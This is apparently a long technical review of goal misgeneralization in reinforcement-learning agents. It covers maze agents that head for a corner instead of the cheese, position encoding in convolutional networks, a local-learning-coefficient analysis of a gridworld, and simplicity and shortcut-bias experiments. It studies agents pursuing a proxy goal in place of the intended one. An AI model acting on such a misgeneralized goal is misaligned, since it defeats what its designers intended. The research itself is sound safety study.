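In a comment on the post he wrote with colleagues, Alex Turner, who supervised the project, used the agent from the 5 by 5 region to dispute the idea that training first selects for reward and leaves inductive bias to break ties. If that were true, he argued, the agent would always go to the cheese, because going to the corner often earns nothing. The real agent doesn't reliably go to either. He also objected to describing its goal as "go to the top-right region", since a mouse that gets there still has to find the cheese.

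Turner's alternative is shard theory, the hypothesis that training gives an agent several goals, each active in situations like those where it led to reward before. In training, the mouse got its reward by approaching cheese that was near it and near the corner. According to the theory, the mouse should later be more likely to go for cheese that is closer to either one, and the regression results roughly matched this.

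Another commenter doubted that anyone believed inductive bias only breaks ties between networks that earn equal reward. If reward took absolute priority, training would almost always produce a network that had memorized the training data, which nobody expects. Both sides of this exchange therefore agreed that inductive bias does more than break ties.

The maze result is weaker evidence than Turner suggests against the view that inductive bias decides between policies with equal training reward, because its strength depends on which policies we consider. Consider the rule "go to the cheese if it is in the training region, and otherwise go to the corner". During training the cheese is always in that region, so this rule makes the same moves and earns the same reward as "always go to the cheese". Reward can rule out a policy of always going to the corner, but not one of going there only when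 the cheese is outside the training region. The real agent's behavior is less clear-cut than this rule, but it too finds the cheese whenever the cheese is in the training region, so inductive bias still has to decide between policies that reward can't separate.

The agent's behavior refutes the assumption that training selects between two single goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. If it did, the agent should have learned to reach the cheese as soon as the region containing the cheese became wide enough that going to the corner reduced its reward. Training adjusts one network a little at a time and can leave it with parts of several rules, some of which would perform badly alone.

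A tendency to go to the corner could survive training on such a mixture because, from most squares of a large maze, the route to cheese in the 5 by 5 region is also the route to the corner until shortly before the end. A successful episode therefore strengthens both the tendency to go to the corner and the tendency to go to the cheese. Only the choice at the final branches depends on where the cheese is, and a mouse that tries the wrong branch and comes back loses little reward. With the discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 20 steps reduces the reward by about 2%.

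A common reply to Turner's interpretation is that the mixture comes from a simple task or unfinished training, and that a slightly better training process would have produced an agent that always goes for the cheese. Unfinished training is the less convincing explanation, because the mouse already found the cheese every time in the region where training had placed it. More episodes of the same kind would contain almost no failures to learn from, and none would penalize going to the corner when the cheese is far away. Longer training might still change the agent slowly, but the reward gives little reason to expect it.

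The narrowness of the task is a better explanation. The agents improved as the region grew, but the corner's influence did not fade quickly. Mini and colleagues found that, for every agent with a region from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, the mouse was less likely to get the cheese the further the cheese was from the corner, after accounting for the two distances from the decision square. A 15 by 15 region covers 36% of the largest mazes and all of many smaller ones, so that agent had plenty of practice with cheese in varied places. The estimates are rough, with about 550 mazes per agent, but the effect is in the same direction for every agent.

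Widening the region in one corner adds places where the cheese can be but keeps them all on the same side of the maze. Scattering 25 possible squares across the maze would give as many places as the 5 by 5 region and remove most of the link with the corner. If the agent then went to the cheese almost everywhere, the mix of going to the cheese and going to the corner would be due to where the cheese was in training, not to the small number of places or the simplicity of mazes in general.

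The mixture is also evidence about why networks favour position at all. "Always go to the cheese" is shorter to state than a rule that switches between cheese and corner, and it earns just as much reward in training. A strong preference for simple rules should therefore have produced it, unless a rule that is short in words is not simple for the network. The learning-speed explanation fits more easily. The agent could have learned to head for the corner early, added a response to the cheese when the corner was no longer enough, and kept the older tendency because the reward no longer penalized it. Confirming that order would require testing copies of the network saved at different stages of training, not just the finished one.

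## How a convolutional network reads position

An agent can learn to head for the corner early in training only if its network can easily locate the corner. This may be hard for a convolutional network, because each layer applies the same filters everywhere in the image. Such a layer should detect the cheese equally well wherever it is, but should be poor at distinguishing one place from another. If nothing else affected how the network handles position, position would be harder to use than the cheese, contrary to the salience explanation.

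### The same filter everywhere

Take a row of eight pixels and a filter that adds each pixel to its right-hand neighbour. An object two pixels wide makes the row 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0, and the filter's outputs are 1 2 1 0 0 0 0. If the object moves three pixels to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 and the outputs become 0 0 0 1 2 1 0. The pattern 1 2 1 has moved three places too. This property is translation equivariance. If $T$ shifts the image and $f$ is the layer, then away from the edges

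$$f(Tx)=T f(x).$$

A convolutional network applies each filter at every position in an image, so a filter that learns to detect an object in one place can detect it everywhere. If the next step keeps only the filter's largest output, the result is the same wherever the object is, and its location is lost. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small test of this idea, in which a network trains on plus signs and circles near the centre of an image and then has to tell them apart near the corners. The network ends by keeping only the largest value in each channel, so it should also work at the new positions.

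A maze agent can't discard location like this, because the right move depends on where the mouse and its target are. The objection also overstates what equivariance implies. When a pattern moves in the image, the response to it moves in the grid of outputs, so a later layer can read the pattern's location from the grid, even though a single output doesn't reveal where in the image it came from.

### Separate weights for every location

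Langosco and colleagues based their network on the Impala design, whose convolutional layers form three blocks. Each block halves the height and width of the grid, so a 64 by 64 image becomes an 8 by 8 grid. In the standard size, this grid has 32 channels, or 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 numbers. These numbers go into a dense layer with 256 outputs. Each output has its own weight for every input, so the layer has 2,048 × 256 = 524,288 weights, plus 256 constants.

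The count agrees with *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025), which gives the network 626,256 parameters and puts 83.76% of them in this one layer. So most of the weights in a convolutional agent are in a layer that isn't convolutional, where each weight is tied to one part of the image. The maze agent with the cheese-tracking channels has a wider network, but the same reasoning applies to it.

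The dense layer could explain why an agent ignores cheese that has moved. Suppose one channel responds only to cheese. The dense layer receives it as 64 separate inputs, one for each cell of the grid. The gradient for the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_{ij}}=x_i\,\delta_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the input and $\delta_j$ is how strongly the expected return $J$ depends on the total arriving at output $j$. If the cheese is always in the same cell, the other 63 inputs are always zero and their weights keep their random starting values. The filter can then detect cheese anywhere, but the dense layer has learned how to respond to it in only one place.

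Real channels also respond to other things, and the corner of a small maze isn't in the same cell as the corner of a large one. But the simplified case fits the gradual improvement that Langosco and colleagues saw as they enlarged the region containing the cheese, since each new square would train the weights for another part of the image. It doesn't explain why the mouse goes to an empty corner, because for that the network must have learned something about the corner itself.

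Trumpp and colleagues removed most of the location-specific weights by averaging each channel over the whole grid before the dense layer. In the standard-size network, this reduces the dense layer's inputs from 2,048 to 32. To measure the effect, they shifted the characters in the game Bigfish against an unchanged background. The ordinary network's action probabilities changed substantially, while the averaging network's were much more stable. The averaging network also did better on new levels across the Procgen games, with the largest gains in games whose view doesn't follow the agent.

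In CoinRun, where the view follows the agent, the ordinary network did better early in training but lost this advantage in longer training on harder levels. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that positional information may be a helpful bias only early on. That would fit the learning-speed explanation, but the ordinary network had no such advantage in Caveflyer, another game with a centred view. The experiments never moved a goal that had stayed in one place during training, so they don't show whether averaging would make an agent follow the cheese.

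### How the edge of the image marks position

Even the convolutional layers aren't perfectly equivariant. A filter at the edge of an image extends past the last pixel, so networks usually surround the image with zeros, which is called zero padding. A filter that adds each number to its left-hand neighbour turns a blank row of four pixels, 1 1 1 1, into 1 2 2 2, because the first pixel's left-hand neighbour is a padding zero. A second layer with the same filter gives 1 3 4 4, and a third gives 1 4 7 8. The four identical pixels now have different values, which rise from left to right.

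Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether real networks contain this kind of information. They took networks already trained to classify photographs, froze their weights, and attached a single small convolutional layer without padding. They trained this layer to produce the same map for every photograph, with values that increased steadily from left to right. The layer could succeed only if the frozen network's activations contained information about each pixel's position.

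They scored the maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted values are in the right order and about 0 if their order is unrelated to the correct one. On new photographs, the small layer scored 0.012 when it worked directly from the image. It scored 0.742 with activations from VGG16, a network with 16 layers, and 0.933 with those from the much deeper ResNet-152. The scores were similar or higher on completely black or white images, so the networks weren't inferring position from the content of the photographs. In VGG16, later layers also gave better maps than early ones, which is expected if the information spreads inward from the edges.

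When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, the score fell to 0.381, but this comparison isn't quite fair because the network had learned its weights with padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) fixed this by training a five-layer network separately with each type of padding. The score was 0.406 with zeros, 0.296 with pixels copied from the opposite side of the image, and 0.204 with no padding. Zero padding is clearly a major source of positional information, but the score of 0.204 is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding".

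Later work supports this mechanism. *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024) compared four types of padding in networks that predict how objects move. When the input image was constant and the filters had bias terms, only zero padding gave good predictions. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) applies the same idea to image generators, where zeros near a pixel indicate how close it is to the boundary. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) notes that shrinking the grid also breaks equivariance, through an effect called aliasing. If a layer keeps every second value and the input shifts by one pixel, the output can't shift by half a cell, so its values change instead. This makes the network sensitive to small shifts but doesn't provide information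 about which side of the image it is processing.

None of these experiments used game agents. They make it very likely that a maze agent's network has positional information available, but they don't show that this information is easier to use than information about the cheese.

### Walls and constant directions

Padding and dense layers can only give a position in the image. The corner's place in the image depends on the size of the maze, so the maze agent's network also has to use the outer walls to find it.

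Convolution is good at detecting both walls and cheese. But a maze contains many bends with a wall above and a wall to the right, and only the outer corner has nothing but wall beyond it. The outer corner is in effect another object for the network to detect, and recognising it takes a wider view than recognising the cheese. Equivariance doesn't obviously favour either the corner or the cheese. The end wall that CoinRun's critic used is a simpler landmark than the corner.

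The actor in CoinRun needed even less, because a policy can favour moving right by adding a constant to the scores of the actions that go right, whatever is on the screen, as the bias $b$ did in the corridor. The policy still has to detect the lava and the monsters, but its preference for moving right doesn't depend on detecting a target or a position. The objection from convolution therefore doesn't apply to this kind of positional rule.

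A network that follows such a rule may not need to detect the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents request help from a supervisor in unfamiliar situations. When the agents' internal state determined when to request help, they did so only after making mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. An earlier analysis of a different CoinRun agent found a feature that responded to coins, so the result probably depends on the network or the method of analysis.

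### Coordinates instead of pixels

If convolution or padding caused the preference for position, the preference should disappear when the input lists the objects and their coordinates. The corridor gives a reason to expect that it will persist. The network there learned to move right when its input was two cell numbers, and it learned to reach the prize only when given the prize's offset.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested object-centric agents on altered Atari games. These agents first extract the objects from the screen, along with properties such as position, colour and size, and base their decisions on those. As expected, colour changes hardly affected them. But their scores fell sharply on most gameplay changes, even though these were meant to make the games easier and people mostly scored higher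 on the same versions. The best of these agents, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% on 9 of 15 games.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work in which both pixel-based and symbolic agents learned to rely on the paddle, and did worse when the paddle was hidden or behaved differently. An agent that receives coordinates can read the ball's height as easily as the paddle's, so visual difficulty can't explain why the symbolic agents relied on the paddle.

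These tests show that listing the objects isn't enough to make an agent use the right one. They are only indirect evidence about whether agents learn to reach a place or an object, because most of them don't move a target that was always in one place, and a drop in score doesn't show that the agent is competently pursuing something else.

### Taking position away

The closest experiment to a direct test comes from robotics. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to put a pen in a pen holder by imitating human demonstrations. The holder was always in the same place, so the robot could learn to reach either the holder or that location. In the test, they moved the holder by 5 or 10 cm.

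When the policy received readings of the arm's own pose along with the camera images, it never succeeded when the holder was moved. Without the readings, it succeeded in 58% of trials. When the researchers also removed the fixed overhead camera, leaving only the cameras on the robot's wrist, it succeeded every time. All three versions worked perfectly with the holder in its usual place. These policies chose movements relative to the hand's current position, while policies that chose absolute positions failed even without the pose readings.

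The robot had also trained with the table at a single height. At new heights, the policy with pose readings always failed. Adding random errors of up to 5 cm to the height reading raised its success rate to 63%, and removing all the pose readings raised it to 98%. Training on demonstrations at a range of heights raised it to only 12%, but the test heights were outside that range. *GeoPos* (2024) uses similar random shifts in an image generator so that the generator learns where features are relative to each other instead of where they are in the image.

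This is good evidence that a learner can switch from the place to the object when its inputs lack absolute position. But the robot copied demonstrations and received no reward, and its main model had previous training that may have helped it recognise objects. Two other types of model improved by a similar amount, to 52% and 53%, with the overhead camera still in use. No published experiment appears to do the same for an agent trained by reward, with the object fixed in training and moved in the test.

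An agent-centred view wasn't enough to make the CoinRun agent learn to seek the coin, because moving in a constant direction works equally well from any viewpoint. But the centred view may explain why only a few misplaced coins were needed to correct the agent. A coin just ahead of the agent appears in the same part of the image anywhere in the level, so the dense layer can use the same weights for it. In the maze, by contrast, cheese in a new square appears in a new part of the image.

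Randomly shifting the whole maze picture would expose more of those weights to the cheese, but the outer walls would move with it. The cheese would still always be in the top right corner of the maze, which the network could find by its walls. A designer would have to move the cheese relative to the walls to make them useless as a guide, and that would change the task that made the two goals indistinguishable.

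## A gridworld that measures how complex each policy is

The simplicity explanation starts by comparing the two rules in words. "Go right" is shorter than "go right, because the coin is there", so training that favours shorter rules should pick "go right" when both earn the same reward.

### Which language to measure in

The length of a description depends on the language. A programming language for robots might have a built-in command for "step toward the nearest object" but describe places only by their distances from each wall. In that language, the object goal takes one command and the positional proxy takes several. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, also depends on the language. Switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount, but for two rules this short, that amount can be larger than the difference between their complexities.

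Researchers have therefore tried to define simplicity by what is easy for networks to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several measures, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between a classifier's answers, the number of parameters a model needs to learn the function, and how well a linear model can read the feature from a network before training. Paren expects such measures to agree for most functions, since they all reflect how much information it takes to describe the function. That helps little when two functions are almost equally simple, as they can be in the corridor, where changing the input format was enough to switch the network from the place to the prize.

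A better test would compute complexity from the network's own weights. Elliott and colleagues did this in a simplified version of a gridworld that Abdel Sadek and colleagues had built to study goal misgeneralization.

### Cheese in the Corner

In the gridworld, called Cheese in the Corner, a mouse moves around a 13 by 13 grid with walls and one piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The network receives the grid as three layers of yes-or-no values, one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, so it doesn't have to recognise the cheese from pixels. A mixing parameter, α, sets the share of training levels with the cheese in a random place. In the rest, the cheese is in the top left corner.

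Most levels with random cheese are distinguishing, so a mouse that ignores the cheese can lose reward in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the loss may be too small to matter. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a share α of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that is optimal for the corner is also optimal for the cheese in all the other levels, and in the distinguishing ones it can lose at most 1. Its average return in training, $V(\pi_{\text{corner}})$, is therefore close to the best achievable, $V^{*}$:

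$$V(\pi_{\text{corner}})\;\ge\;V^{*}-\alpha.$$

Training that only gets within ε of the best return could end with this policy if α is no larger than ε. If a share β of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than $C$ in each of them, it loses more than $\beta C$ on average. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and $C$ = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment.

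This theorem doesn't predict that training will find the corner policy, because a policy that goes to the cheese is exactly optimal and so is also within the margin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias.

The researchers trained agents with PPO at values of α from 0.001% to 10%, and at 0% and 100%, then tested them on distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, the agents misgeneralized until α reached about 10%. At α = 1%, they still went to the corner, although they could lose up to 1% of the available reward by ignoring the cheese.

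In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels prevented most of the failures. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but going to the corner seems harder to train away than running right, even though running right is the shorter rule.

Results from two other games are mixed on whether networks give up an object more readily than a place. In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy is a second object, a dish that usually shares a square with the cheese, and agents learned to go to the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. But in a version of the keys and chests game, whose proxy is also a kind of object, agents again needed about 10%.

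The correction is also gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese to each possible square in one wall layout. Agents trained with a higher α reached the cheese in more of these positions, much as the agents in the earlier maze experiments improved when the region containing the cheese grew.

The work mainly aimed to find a remedy, which is to choose training levels adversarially. The training program estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps returning to the levels where regret is highest. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is outside the corner, so the agent sees more of those levels. At α = 1%, every version of this method trained agents that went to the cheese, and the strongest version worked at every positive α tested. The method works by adding evidence against going to the corner, without changing the network's bias. At α = 0, there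 are no levels with the cheese outside the corner to return to, unless the program can create them by editing other levels.

### Complexity as a count of constraints

Elliott and colleagues measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Of all the weight settings close to a network's trained weights, some fraction give a regret within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the trained network's. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this fraction shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC.

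A few small examples show what $\lambda$ measures. If a model has one weight and its regret is $w^2$, a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ allows values of $w$ up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on either side of zero. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter makes this range 10 times narrower, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With two weights and a regret of $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the same change makes the allowed area 100 times smaller, so $\lambda = 1$. If the second weight has no effect on the regret, $\lambda$ is again 1/2. If the regret is flatter around its minimum, as with $w^4$, a single weight contributes only 1/4.

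The LLC is thus roughly half the number of constraints that the weights must satisfy to preserve the network's performance. A policy that doesn't depend on the cheese may leave many of the weights that could process the cheese free to vary, which would give it a lower LLC. Unlike description length, the LLC doesn't require choosing a language, because the architecture and the training levels determine it.

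### The trade-off between regret and complexity

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, connects the LLC to learning. The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and revises these probabilities as data arrive. Watanabe's work concerned models that predict data, and Elliott and colleagues extend it to reinforcement learning. After $n$ trajectories, their learner gives the weights $w$ a probability proportional to

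$$e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w),$$

where $G_n(w)$ is the regret estimated from those trajectories and $\varphi(w)$ is the probability density before any data.

To find out how much probability a region of similar networks holds, we have to add up this expression over the region. Let $G$ be the regret of the best network there. Networks with a regret more than about $1/n$ above $G$ contribute very little, and by the definition of the LLC, those within $1/n$ take up a fraction of about $n^{-\lambda}$. The total is then roughly $e^{-nG}\,n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

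$$F_n \approx nG+\lambda\log n.$$

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. Regret raises the free energy in proportion to $n$, while complexity raises it only in proportion to the logarithm of $n$. With little data, a simple policy can beat a better but more complex one. With enough data, the policy with less regret always wins. If a simple policy has regret $G_1$ and LLC $\lambda_1$, and a complex one has lower regret $G_2$ and higher LLC $\lambda_2$, the preference switches when

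$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{G_1-G_2}.$$

Suppose the LLCs differ by 10 and the regrets by 0.01. The right-hand side is then 1,000, and with natural logarithms the switch comes abruptly at about $n$ = 9,100. At 9,000 trajectories, the formula still favours the simple policy by about 3 to 1, but at 10,000 it favours the complex one by about 2,700 to 1.

Now suppose that both policies have the same regret, as the corner and the cheese do when the cheese never leaves the corner. The terms in $n$ cancel, leaving odds of

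$$n^{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}$$

in favour of the simpler policy. With the same LLC gap of 10, that is $10^{30}$ to 1 after 1,000 trajectories. The preference never switches, and more data of the same kind only strengthens it. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the initial probabilities, which can matter when $n$ is small. Even so, this is the most precise form the simplicity explanation has taken. It predicts that networks will go to the place if, in the levels they trained on, going to the place has the lower LLC.

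### Three stages on the way to the cheese

To look for this trade-off in real training, Elliott and colleagues removed the inner walls from Cheese in the Corner. The outer ring of the 13 by 13 grid is a wall, which leaves 121 free cells and 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, few enough to calculate the regret exactly. They trained a network with 15 convolutional layers using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. According to them, an agent trained at α = 0 learns to seek only the corner, while at α = 1 training does not favour the corner and no corner stage appears. At values of α from 0.4 to 0.7, many agents went through three stages, with long plateaus and fairly sudden changes.

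The table gives the average LLC estimates from 25 training runs with different random seeds, at α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.42 | 5.65 |
| 2 | Heads for the top left corner, by way of the cheese if it lies on a shortest route | 126.17 | 47.04 |
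| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 328.69 | 85.21 |

Regret fell at each transition and the LLC rose, as the theory predicts. The stages differed by much more than the variation between runs could explain. Elliott and colleagues also checked whether the LLC was just regret on another scale. If it were, the three stages' averages would lie on a straight line when plotted against regret, and they clearly did not. The overall size of the weights doesn't explain the pattern either, because it grew smoothly throughout training.

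Only the first stage ignores the cheese completely. In the second, a mouse directly below the cheese goes up to it, and a mouse directly to its right goes left, so the network already uses the cheese's location. But the mouse never moves right or down, so it can reach randomly placed cheese in only 4,235 of the 14,520 arrangements, or 29%. At α = 0.6, it misses the cheese in more than 40% of training episodes, yet training stays at this stage for a long time.

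Agents can skip the corner stage. With a discount factor of 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, they went straight from the first stage to the third. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings in the table because those settings produced both transitions most often.

The discount factor also affected when the second stage began. A mouse in the first stage reaches the corner but wastes moves bumping into walls. A lower discount factor penalizes this delay more, which widens the regret gap between the first two stages and should make the switch happen earlier. As the theory predicts, raising the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.99 delays the second stage by about 1,000 updates in a formula that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs. However, the learning-speed explanation predicts the same delay, because a smaller difference in return would also slow gradient training.

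The LLC figures need careful interpretation because they describe a particular setting of the weights, so two networks that behave identically can have different LLCs. In the third stage, the estimates drifted downward while the policy hardly changed, because training kept moving the weights toward simpler representations of it.

The other reason is how the LLC was estimated. Elliott and colleagues repeatedly added random noise to the trained weights, while pulling them toward low regret and toward their original values. They then multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means that the disturbed networks' regret was on average about 0.33 higher than the trained network's. For comparison, going from the third stage back to the second raises regret by about 0.37. The LLC is defined by networks that are almost as good as the trained one, but these estimates include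 some that are much worse. The ranking of the stages is probably more reliable than the numbers.

### From the ideal learner to the trained network

The free energy formula describes a learner that weighs all possible networks at once, while real training changes one network in small steps. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relation between the two an open problem, and use the theory only to make qualitative predictions.

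Between the second and third stages, the LLC gap is about 203 and the regret gap about 0.37, so the ideal learner should come to prefer the cheese after roughly 4,600 trajectories. Each of their training updates used 9,600, so one update should be enough. But in the run they describe in detail, the agent was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates, or some 19 million trajectories.

Errors in the LLC estimates can't explain this. The network has about 197,000 weights, based on the layer sizes that Elliott and colleagues list. An LLC is never more than half the number of weights, so the limit is about 99,000. A switch after 19 million trajectories would require an LLC gap of more than 400,000. The theory could still fit if each trajectory counted for far less than one observation, but there is no independent estimate of how much less. A more natural reading of the long second stage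 is that gradient training is slow to teach the network to use the cheese when it is to the right or below. If so, the experiment is better evidence for the learning-speed explanation than for the preference of an ideal learner.

The experiment also doesn't fully meet the theory's conditions. The formula applies to local minima of the regret, where no small change to the weights lowers it. Training eventually left the corner stage through small changes, so that stage may have been a long, nearly flat slope rather than a minimum. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the weights gives an exactly optimal policy, but a network of this kind always gives suboptimal actions some probability.

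### What happens when the cheese never moves

Elliott and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization is arguably an example of training favouring a simpler policy over a better one. If they had stopped the run after 2,000 updates, the agent would have gone to the corner when its designer wanted it to go to the cheese. But at α = 0.6, more training corrects this. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with the object in a fixed place, so the reward gave the agents no reason to change however long training went on. The matching case here is α = 0, where the two policies have equal regret and the second calculation applies. Whether that calculation favours the corner depends on which policy has the lower LLC at α = 0.

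We can't answer that from the values in the table, because the LLC depends on the levels used to calculate the regret. In the corridor, for example, the first network's score was $ua+vp+b$, and the prize's cell $p$ was always 7 in training. Adding 1 to $v$ and subtracting 7 from $b$ leaves every training score unchanged, so the weights can move freely in that direction. If the prize sometimes appeared in other cells, the same change would alter the network's decisions, and the direction would no longer be free.

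The same applies to a mouse that seeks the cheese. At α = 0.6, its weights have to lead it to cheese anywhere in the grid. At α = 0, its regret stays at zero even if a change to the weights stops it from finding cheese away from the corner. The requirements that presumably made the third stage so complex no longer apply, so the LLC gap of 203 could shrink, disappear or change sign.

Elliott and colleagues did estimate the LLC at α = 0, using agents that had trained with some random cheese. The second and third stages both have zero regret in this case, but the transition between them often appeared as a spike in the LLC estimate or a sudden change in its slope. The estimates varied much more than before, both within runs and between them, and they give no averages for the two stages. They have therefore shown that seeking the cheese is more complex than going to the corner when the cheese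 moves around, but they haven't shown this for the case where the cheese stays in the corner.

A direct test would train some agents at α = 0 and others with random cheese, then compare the LLCs of both groups at α = 0. It would need either many more runs or a less noisy way of estimating the LLC. If the agents that seek the corner had clearly lower LLCs, the simplicity explanation would have its best support so far. If the two groups had similar LLCs, the free energy formula would not explain why networks learn to reach the place instead of the cheese.

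### Patterns of different lengths

A simpler question is whether networks prefer simpler features at all when several are available. Paren studied this with parity, a pattern whose complexity is easy to control. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s in a hidden half of the positions is odd or even. For example, if the first and third of four bits matter, 1001 is odd and 1011 is even. There are 12,870 ways to choose the hidden positions in a 16-bit string and 705,432 in a 22-bit string, so a longer parity takes more information to specify. It is also harder for a network to extract.

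Paren trained Transformers (the architecture behind large language models) and multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of dense layers). Longer parities were harder for both to learn. With 8,000 examples, both reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits and gave the right answer for new strings, although the training set contained at most about an eighth of all possible strings. Many other functions would have fitted the training data, including one that memorized it, so a bias toward structured rules helped.

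With ten times as many examples, the perceptron learned parities of 22 bits, but the Transformer did worse when the number of training steps stayed the same. On 18-bit parities, it got only 50.6% of its training examples right, barely better than guessing. Paren attributes this to slower training. When the number of steps was increased to match the larger datasets, the Transformer learned parities of up to 20 bits. So how complex a feature a network can learn depends partly on how long it trains, and a feature that seems too complex may just need more training.

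Paren also gave the networks competing features. In one experiment, a parity of 8 bits predicted the label 85% of the time, and a second parity varied in length and accuracy. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network always learned to use the more accurate feature, even when it was longer. In another experiment, five short parities were each right 60% of the time and one longer parity was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted nearly all the training data but generally failed to use the perfect feature once it reached 10 bits. When the weak parities had only 2 bits, the networks failed from 14 bits on.

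These results suggest that networks prefer simpler features, but that better evidence can overcome this preference, as randomly placed cheese does in the gridworld. Its strength differs between architectures. Transformers coped better with unreliable labels and worse with long parities, which Paren interprets as a stronger simplicity bias. However, the Transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause of the difference.

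Paren tested neither convolutional networks nor agents trained by reward, so applying the findings to the mouse takes some guesswork. Longer parities are both more complex and slower to learn, so the experiments can't separate the simplicity explanation from the learning-speed one. The competing features also always differed in how well they predicted the label, which leaves out the case most relevant to the place and the object. A closer parallel would give the network a short parity and a long one that both always predict the label correctly.

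## Image classifiers offered two equally good features

An experiment can test the salience explanation by giving a network two features with the same predictivity, meaning that both indicate the right answer equally reliably in the training data. If the explanation is right, the network will favour the more salient one. Much of the literature calls salience "availability".

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen ran an early experiment of this kind. Each picture showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, at a random place in the image. In some training sets, colour and shape always went together (every triangle might be red, for example), so a network could get every label right from either one. Hermann and Lampinen trained two standard convolutional classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, then froze the weights and tested how well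 a linear classifier could predict each feature from the activations in the later layers.

When colour and shape both predicted every label, colour could be read almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to read. ResNet-50 showed the same order of colour, shape and texture. Untrained networks with random weights did too, and training mainly strengthened the feature that was already easier to read.

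A linear readout shows what information a network contains, which may differ from what the network uses to answer. Hermann and Lampinen measured what it uses directly in a second experiment, with 32-bit strings instead of pictures. Half of each string held an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half held a harder one that depends on how bits combine. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's match rate varied between training sets. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

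So a network may use a less reliable feature because it is easier to learn. But these networks had only 256 training examples, which may have been too few to learn the harder feature well.

### Amplifying one feature

Colour and shape differ in so many ways that it is hard to say how much more salient one is than the other. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets in which the experimenter can set salience directly. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ and $z_c$. Each number averages $\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign predicts the label more reliably when $\mu$ is larger. When $\mu$ is about 1.28, the sign matches the label 90% of the time, which is a predictivity of 0.9.

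The network doesn't receive the two numbers themselves. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are the features' amplifications. If $\alpha_s$ is 64 times $\alpha_c$, the first feature causes much larger changes in the input, but it is no more reliable than before. A classifier could cancel the difference by giving that feature a weight 64 times smaller. Amplification therefore changes how easy a feature is to pick up without changing how useful it is.

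The researchers also change a feature's salience by nesting it, which means passing it through a small random network before adding it to the input. The learner then has to undo several nonlinear steps to recover the feature.

Using the amplified feature isn't necessarily a mistake, because the best possible classifier may use it too. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with that classifier. They took a 30 by 30 grid of values for the two hidden numbers and recorded the network's decision $\hat y$ at each point. With decisions written as +1 or −1, their measure is

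$$\text{reliance}=\big|\overline{\hat y\,\mathrm{sign}(z_s)}\big|-\big|\overline{\hat y\,\mathrm{sign}(z_c)}\big|,$$

where the bars denote averages over the grid. Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the amplified feature, −1 for one that uses only the other feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the best classifier's.

Suppose the amplified feature has a predictivity of 0.85 and the other 0.9. The two features in these datasets also had a correlation of 0.6 among examples with the same label. The best classifier then gives the more reliable feature about 2.5 times as much weight. A network that weighted them equally would already have a shortcut bias.

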